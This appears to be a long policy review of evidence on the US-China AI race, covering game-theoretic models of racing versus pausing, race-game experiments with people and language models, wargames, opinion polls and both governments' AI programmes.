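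The mathematics is simplest if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level and exactly on it. If they pace along the threshold for ever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk, and a firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If they race for ever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, and the future is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

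λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If safety work advances at half the top speed of development (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.2, the cutoff hazard is 0.10 a year, or roughly a 9.5 percent annual chance of disaster. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard is 0.05, 5 years if it is 0.10, and 4 years if it is 0.15.

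This shows that two firms facing a hazard of 0.15 would both be better off pacing, but not that they will pace, because each firm controls only its own speed. A firm thinking of breaking a pact compares the 5 it gets by keeping the pact with what it would get by racing, first while its rival still paces and then after the rival notices and races too. If the rival notices and responds at once, the firm gains nothing from the rival's restraint and gets only the 4 from a joint race. So with instant observation, the pact holds whenever both firms are better off pacing together than racing together.

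A race already under way can be just as stable. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other carries the frontier upward alone and the hazard does not change. A firm with a small lead can hold the frontier at the threshold for a while and avoid the hazard. But its rival keeps racing, so the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, without the compensation of a slower rival. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, slowing down costs a firm 0.25 a year when it does so alone and 0.10 when both do it. Fudenberg and Koh's three regions follow from these two costs:

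- If the hazard is below 0.10, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.10 and 0.25, both are stable, and what happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 0.25, pacing is stable and racing is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would sometimes slow down alone.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same regions apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

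The middle region is again a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead over a rival determined to race gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going. In the low-hazard region, each firm earns more when both race, so the firms are not trapped. But they count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a hazard of 0.05 a year that the rest of the world might find intolerable.

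Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10, because firms that pace along the threshold give up less growth. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does patience if the danger grows with capability's distance above the threshold. But when capability is already far above the threshold, firms keep racing even in conditions that would have let them pace from the beginning, because waiting for safety work to catch up would mean a long exposure to danger and a lot of lost growth.

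**Hidden capabilities.** AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can therefore break a pact and race in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close because both have the same maximum speed.

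With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.15, the payoff from cheating is 10 − 6 exp(−0.1*L*), where *L* is the lag in years. This payoff is 4 with no lag and exceeds the payoff of 5 from pacing once the lag passes 1.8 years. With a hazard of 0.11, at which pacing is only slightly better than racing, a lag of four months is enough to break the pact. With a hazard above 0.25, pacing survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the gain from cooperating is small. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

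The model describes competition between firms, and its possible application to the US and China appears only in a footnote. The equations would be the same for the two countries, but oversight would be harder to arrange. The US government could order two American companies to admit the same evaluator, whereas an evaluator in both American and Chinese laboratories would need the consent of both governments.

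### Can one side's restraint lower the danger?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher Tan (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It models two rivals who are already racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything.

In a simplified version of the model, deployment has a 50 percent chance of ruin, in which case each rival loses 1,000. Otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −450. If the rival is about to deploy anyway, waiting is worth −500, because the loser suffers the ruin too. Each side therefore prefers to deploy, though both would be better off if nobody did. Raising the loss from ruin to a million does not change this choice, because the loss appears on both sides of the comparison and drops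 out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Tan's "suicide region" covers the conditions in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for doing so. He finds that the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because players remain just as willing to deploy while more deployments carry an expected loss. He also expects that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains.

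The cancellation requires the chance of ruin to be the same whether or not a player waits. If waiting lowered it from 50 to 40 percent in the example, waiting would be worth −400, and the size of the ruin would matter again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can lower the chance of ruin because the rival sees it and may slow down in response. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while Tan's take the opponent's acceleration as given. His model therefore fits the last weeks of a race better than its early years, when each side can still influence what the other does.

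Tan proposes two remedies. One is legal liability for unsafe deployment, which would have to reach twice the loss a single player would suffer from ruin, because both would be ruined. The other is an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is bearable. Tan argues that liability would deter developers even though nobody can collect damages after an extinction, since a developer can't know in advance whether its failure would be survivable. Liability could work between two companies under one legal system, but no court could make the United States or China pay, so prize-sharing is the only one of his remedies with a chance of working between states.

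Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state may want to stop developing superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. The model treats pausing as perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control does harm *C* to each state. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, *C* can be larger than anything a state could win.

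Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let σ measure the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))(1 − *P*) − 1.

The threshold for pausing while the rival races is higher. For level rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (*P* = 0.5, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1), the two thresholds come out at about 1.6 and 8.9. The results fall into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds:

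- **Preemption.** If both governments think a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
- **Trust.** Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- **Safe harmony.** Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.
- **Subversion.** This needs a gap between the rivals. If the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning, it will pause alone once *C* is above about 1.35, while the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. In between, a careful leader faces a reckless follower.

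Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold for evenly matched rivals from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has about the same effect, because states that are less sure it can be built are less willing to take risks to get it.

The danger cancels out in Tan's model but not here, because a state that pauses alone can still win. If it is evenly matched with its rival, it has an 18 percent chance of safely reaching superintelligence first, which lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15 percent to about 12. Because of that small reduction, a very large *C* outweighs everything else. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so the model's "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban.

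Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics. The polls they cite are of Americans, and their list of government actions includes the Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

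### How much of the speed comes from the contest

An AI company might hurry to profit sooner, to beat its competitors, or because other people would bear most of the damage if something went wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these motives. It models three AI labs from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates.

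In the model, delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough to cover the cost of waiting for the money. A racing lab requires about 8.3 percent. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent, and competition for the commercial prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. Under the common rule that would be best for the labs as a group, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

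Gan then removes the causes one at a time. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to account for about 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the original difference. Because the two causes multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, that average is 44 percent.

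Even these percentages depend on Gan's assumptions. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces this figure. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but can't establish whether AI companies actually face incentives that strong.

The model has no foreign rival in it, and the labs race anyway. This supports the view that American companies would hurry without China, at least to the extent that one believes the set-up. The number of competitors matters, though. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, three would spend 50 percent, and four would go to the limit of 95 percent. By the same logic, a Chinese developer selling to the same customers would speed up the other labs just as another American one would.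 (The pattern is less tidy if every added lab also brings its own extra danger. Research shares can then fall as labs are added, though the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated.)

In the model, one lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would bring. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company set its own pace.

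### Why an agreement may run out

A common rule for American labs would leave China free to continue. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), addresses this with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. They agree to stop advancing their AI while continuing safety research, but either could secretly break the agreement.

In his example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own work. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years neither country's AI has improved, but a follower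 that starts cheating then has 16 times as much computing power and would catch up in 5.7 months.

Whether the agreement lasts depends on the cost of monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This threshold is surprisingly low, but it only removes the average gain from cheating. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

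As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and that costs more. At first, monitoring costs each country about 0.9, well below the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. By month 24 it would cost 1.8, and both would rather race. With these numbers, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, it remains worthwhile for 25.5 months, because cooperation is worth more to both.

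The closer the rivals are, the sooner the follower could catch up during a pause. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy, could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but at half the price the agreement could at least begin.

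If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the side that cheats ahead, so the prospects for an agreement depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In the example, no agreement is possible if six months of progress is decisive, but one can last until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. The example quantifies Aschenbrenner's worry about disarmament to zero.

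The months should not be taken literally, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and the main result assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, is a strategic victory. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most powerful AI first. The threat to restart can also fail. Given the scenario's high risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would prefer to keep waiting, since a race would probably kill everyone. The follower would know this, so the agreement could not work until about six months in, when safety research had made a race more survivable.

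Gan also models restraint by the leader alone. In the model, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of global catastrophe. If only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, its own AI becomes safer, but the chance of global catastrophe rises to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous, which lets the less careful follower catch up. This result is the best formal support for the claim that regulating American AI could backfire because of China.

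Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish can then protect the world from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers the global risk of catastrophe to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent that a pause by both countries would bring. Without it, the risk is 99 percent in a race and still 94 percent after the leader's pause. Slowing down for the whole period then works better than pausing. The risk falls to 86 percent if the leader puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 5 percent into capability research, and to 67 percent if the leader goes as slowly as it can while keeping its lead.

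Two other measures would lengthen the follower's catch-up time and so give an agreement longer to run. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip controls, adds 1.3 months, and halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's methods adds 2.9 months. Chip controls appear in the model only as an aid to cooperation, and Gan does not consider whether a government would sign a treaty with a rival that was deliberately holding it back.

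### What changes with the assumptions

Disaster is shared in all of these models. They differ in how bad it can be and in what the players compete for.

| Model | Players | Shared disaster | Prize | What players know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Two or more teams | At worst as bad as losing | Winner gets 1, others 1 − *e* | Nothing, own capability, or everything |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Ends both firms' profits | More profit for a bigger lead | Rival's capability, at once or after a lag |
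| Tan | Two firms or states | Can be any size | Winner takes nearly all | That the rival is already racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Can outweigh the prize | Adjustable, up to winner takes all | Who is ahead, but not whether superintelligence is possible |
| Gan on prizes | Two or more labs, usually three | Destroys every lab's stake | Commercial leadership | Rivals' research effort |
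| Gan on agreements | Two countries | Destroys both countries' stakes | Strategic control | Cheating only if monitoring finds it |

The most robust conclusion is that restraint by everyone achieves more than restraint by one party. A lone pause has no effect in Tan's model, and in Gan's model of labs it yields about a quarter of the benefit of a joint pause. The main exception is Gan's 12-month pause by the leading country, and it holds only if the winner can neutralise the loser's AI.

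It is less certain that greater danger makes rivals more careful. It does in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, where holding back lowers the chance of disaster, but not in Tan's, where the rival will deploy regardless. Frightening evidence about AI can therefore be expected to slow the race if Beijing would respond to American restraint, but not if it would carry on anyway.

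Knowing more about rivals raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, while secrecy breaks agreements in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Gan. The results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use the knowledge only to undercut each other, whereas firms that can respond to cheating need to see it. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful once there is an agreement to protect.

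Close races are more dangerous in most of the models, which is an argument for a large American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, two firms that are exactly level can pace together as long as each can see what the other is doing. Stronger rivalry doesn't always encourage racing in their model either. When each firm's progress hurts the other more (a higher β), racing together becomes less profitable and pacing becomes easier to sustain.

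All the models assume that players calculate their best move correctly, an assumption that experiments with people can test. None of them estimates how dangerous AI is. Fudenberg and Koh don't assign the hazard a numerical value. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, and Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a judgment in someone else's scenario.

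## Experiments, wargames and surveys

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid online volunteers to play a simplified AI race, to see what makes people take risks when they have a competitor.

### A race game played for money

The experiment paired participants, each of whom ran a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

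The company that had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that finished level shared it. Players also earned small sums in each round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. But Unsafe moves raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the game. The loser did not face this risk. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half of it.

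These rules reward a small amount of recklessness. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, against a rival who always plays Safe, nine Safe moves lead to a tie worth 59 units. Replacing one of them with an Unsafe move wins the race with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 units. Nine Unsafe moves average about 12. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* face the same temptation.

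Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The researchers also expected players' appetite for risk to affect their choices, but the gambles players picked before the race did not predict how they played it.

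The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after their first results surprised them. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference that is narrowly significant by the usual statistical test. But 69 percent of this group was South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

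Fernández Domingos and Han found their more interesting results in patterns they looked for afterwards, using regressions covering 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The strongest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that means a 65 percent chance of choosing Unsafe. However, in the type of regression the researchers had originally planned, the coefficient is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. They also warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect, because both players' moves depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

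The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, rests on weaker evidence. One regression finds that players were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were, with a *p*-value of 0.048. (This is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Leaving out one variable, the player's first move, raises it to 0.113. Both figures apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler regressions, which don't let the effect vary with the previous moves, also link being ahead to choosing Unsafe, though not significantly. The experiment therefore adds little support for the idea that developers who fall behind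 take less care over safety, although the idea is plausible and some of the mathematical models predict it.

The experiment also can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a second group that developed the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed. Some of that group would surely have chosen Unsafe too, because it paid more.

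The risk in the game also differs from the danger that people fear most from AI, a catastrophe that would hurt the loser of the race as well as the winner. In the game, a reckless winner loses only their own money, and a player can avoid the setback entirely by losing the race. The experiment doesn't show how people would act if the risk were shared. They might be more careful, since restraint would also keep them from causing a disaster that hurt everyone, themselves included. They might equally be less careful if, like the players in Tan's model, they concluded that their rival would take the risk anyway.

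Experiments of this kind usually recruit students or online volunteers. The volunteers here were 28 years old on average and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A government decides over months, hears arguments from advisers, intelligence agencies and companies, and can talk to its rival or propose inspections. The volunteers could do none of this. They also played companies, not countries, so the way they imitated each other is as much evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic as about the US and China. Han received funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

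### Language models in the same game

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models through the same race and compared their choices with the human participants' over the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the first study. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

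Each model also played in a narrower range of ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the humans. Nearly all the races by the two Claude models fell into two patterns, each of which opens with Safe moves by both players. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it reacted much less than people did to its opponent's last move.

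Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk far more than people did, playing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This resembles the behavior predicted by Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game, in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. Pham and colleagues calculate that, with the model's standard settings, Unsafe play should fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but it did not fall among people.

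Telling a model that it was running a company for a risk-loving executive, rather than a very cautious one, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may also not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

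The study also included races with three, four and five companies, in which GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively. Unsafe play therefore did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. But the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the mathematical models in which additional teams increase the danger. The study is more useful as a warning about using language models as stand-ins for officials in a wargame, because the choice of model and the wording of the instructions could decide the result.

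### Wargames and what their designers assume

Wargames include much of the politics that the race game leaves out, but are far less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the United States and China as well as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Players therefore face a foreign rival and domestic competitors at the same time, a combination that few other sources of evidence on the race include.

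Its facilitators looked back on 43 games they ran over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the situation less stable, and governments had trouble getting companies to act in the national interest. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust. Cybersecurity was important in many games, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

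The agreements are notable because players looked for a way out of the race even though the game is about one. But the evidence comes from the experience of the facilitators, who had an interest in the game teaching something useful. The racing is weak evidence because the designers had put players in rival teams and given them powerful AI to compete for. Players who want to win may race harder than the officials they represent. They may also cooperate more easily, because they are in the same room and can't lose an election over a concession.

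The research organisation RAND has run a larger programme of exercises on crises involving AGI. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is about 13 people in each. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a scenario. Each scenario is both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign of progress towards transformative AI.

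Some scenarios have little to do with racing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend an American response to a robot insurgency.

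RAND designed the exercises to find out how the United States should prepare and respond, and they are well suited to that. They can reveal options that officials overlook, or powers that the government turns out to lack. They are less suited to judging whether rivalry causes racing, because the crisis has already begun when each exercise starts, and because the American participants can only guess how China would respond to their recommendations.

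### Does talk of China change what people want?

A survey could test whether talk of a race weakens support for safety rules by telling a random half of respondents that China is close behind, telling the other half nothing about China, and asking everyone about regulation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran a fairly similar experiment as part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, according to its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

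Some respondents read a short article in which a national security official called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to the common good. The rest read no article. GovAI then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

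The call to stay ahead of China did little to change answers to either question. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. The Hawking article described the same danger without a comparable effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording. The evidence is also weak because only one clear effect appeared across three articles and two questions.

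The experiment does not establish that race talk is harmless, for two reasons. First, all the respondents, including those who read no article, had been told at the start that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares people who heard about the race with people who heard more about it. Second, the questions were about military spending and cooperation. Common safety standards appeared as an example of cooperation, but GovAI did not ask whether the United States should regulate its own companies or slow them down.

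In a newer project, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu plan to ask 2,200 people in each of the two countries whether their government should encourage or restrict a technology, varying where the technology is said to come from. In a pilot with 199 Americans, describing a technology as foreign lowered support by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. The pilot is too small to show much about competitors in particular. Its averages show less support for a competitor's technology than for a friendly country's, but its main regression suggests the reverse. Even a clear result would be about the use of Chinese products, which people can oppose without wanting American companies to move faster.

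### What Americans and Chinese people tell pollsters

Most Americans care about leading in AI, though how much they care depends on how pollsters ask. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. RAND interprets this as a resounding yes to the idea of a race that America must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, suggests less urgency. In that survey, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all.

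Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans believed China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 percent believed the United States was. Since the best American models were ahead, this resembles the mistaken belief in a missile gap. But the people who thought China was ahead were not clearly the ones who most wanted to race, and party seems to matter more than fear of being behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent versus 30 percent) and much less likely to consider American leadership very important (34 percent versus 54 percent).

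In polls that set speed against safety, most respondents choose safety. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62 percent of voters favoured strict rules in March 2025 and 20 percent favoured fewer.

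These questions somewhat favor regulation, since few people will tell a pollster that they want to reduce safety rules. They also omit the risk that politicians mention most, losing to China. But mentioning that risk doesn't seem to reverse the answer. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority still preferred stricter rules even if they might mean giving up the lead to China, though Republicans were less supportive than Democrats. Semafor reported a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology, but a campaign by artists and other creative workers had commissioned it.

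Respondents don't seem to change their minds much when they hear the case against regulation. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals before Congress that the survey covered, as well as a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

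Many Americans want to hold China back and regulate AI at home. In an earlier poll of 1,040 people, TIME reported, 63 percent thought exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal. The same pollster found broad support for developing AI with guardrails. So politicians who oppose safety rules because of China are probably not following the average voter. They may instead be following voters who care unusually strongly about China, or the companies that would have to obey the rules. People give up nothing by stating a preference to a pollster, and these surveys don't show how many would change their vote over it.

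There is less evidence about Chinese opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, followed by Germany and Brazil, and was still considerable in South Africa and India, which ranked lowest. But the question didn't mention any drawbacks of regulation or competition with other countries, so the answers don't show whether Chinese respondents would still want strict rules if the United States might pull further ahead. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, but focused on military uses of AI. Even a clear Chinese majority for slowing AI development might influence policy less than an American one, because China's leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

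## What the two governments plan, fund and say

Governments usually give reasons for their AI programmes in plans, orders and speeches. These are good evidence of the motives officials were willing to state, and budgets are good evidence of what governments paid for. Neither can show whether a government would have acted the same way without a rival, since an agency, like a company, may mention China simply because the argument is persuasive.

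| Programme | Aim | Money | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China commission's proposal, November 2024 | Race to AGI and acquire it | No figure | None |
| Trump's AI order, January 2025 | Keep and extend American dominance in AI | No figure | An action plan within 180 days |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance through innovation, infrastructure and exports | No figure | None for the plan as a whole |
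| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Faster science, using AI at the national laboratories | Whatever Congress grants | A first demonstration within 270 days |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | An "AI-first" military | No single figure | New models in use within 30 days of release |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | World leadership | No spending total | Stages ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | AI throughout the economy | No figure | 70 percent adoption by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 |
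| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Growth and technological self-reliance | No total for AI | 2030 |

Most of these programmes have no budget of their own because companies pay for most frontier AI, especially in the United States. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) puts private investment in AI in 2023 at $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. These figures overstate the American advantage because the Chinese state also finances AI through banks and investment funds. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in finance over five years, though for the whole AI industry rather than frontier models specifically. A new national AI fund started the same month with 60 billion yuan.

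### American plans

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went furthest by making a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted long government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the project when supplies were short. It attached no safety conditions. According to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*, the commission's reason was that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap with the best American models. That was a fair description of Chinese engineering, but it doesn't show that Beijing had an AGI programme for the United States to race.

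Trump's January 2025 AI order is the document people cite most often as a retreat from safety. Three days earlier, he had revoked Biden's AI order as one item in a long list of Biden-era measures (paragraph "ggg", as reproduced by CustomsMobile). The new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It has no safety provisions of its own and does not mention China. Its stated reasons are American leadership, free markets and keeping "ideological bias" out of AI systems, so the connection with China rests on what officials said elsewhere.

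The White House cited the AI race as the reason for its AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models around the world, whereas Biden's team had concentrated on keeping key technology from rivals. The plan also includes safety proposals, including research into how models reach their answers and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None of these proposals obliges an AI company to delay a release, and the plan directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they hand out federal money.

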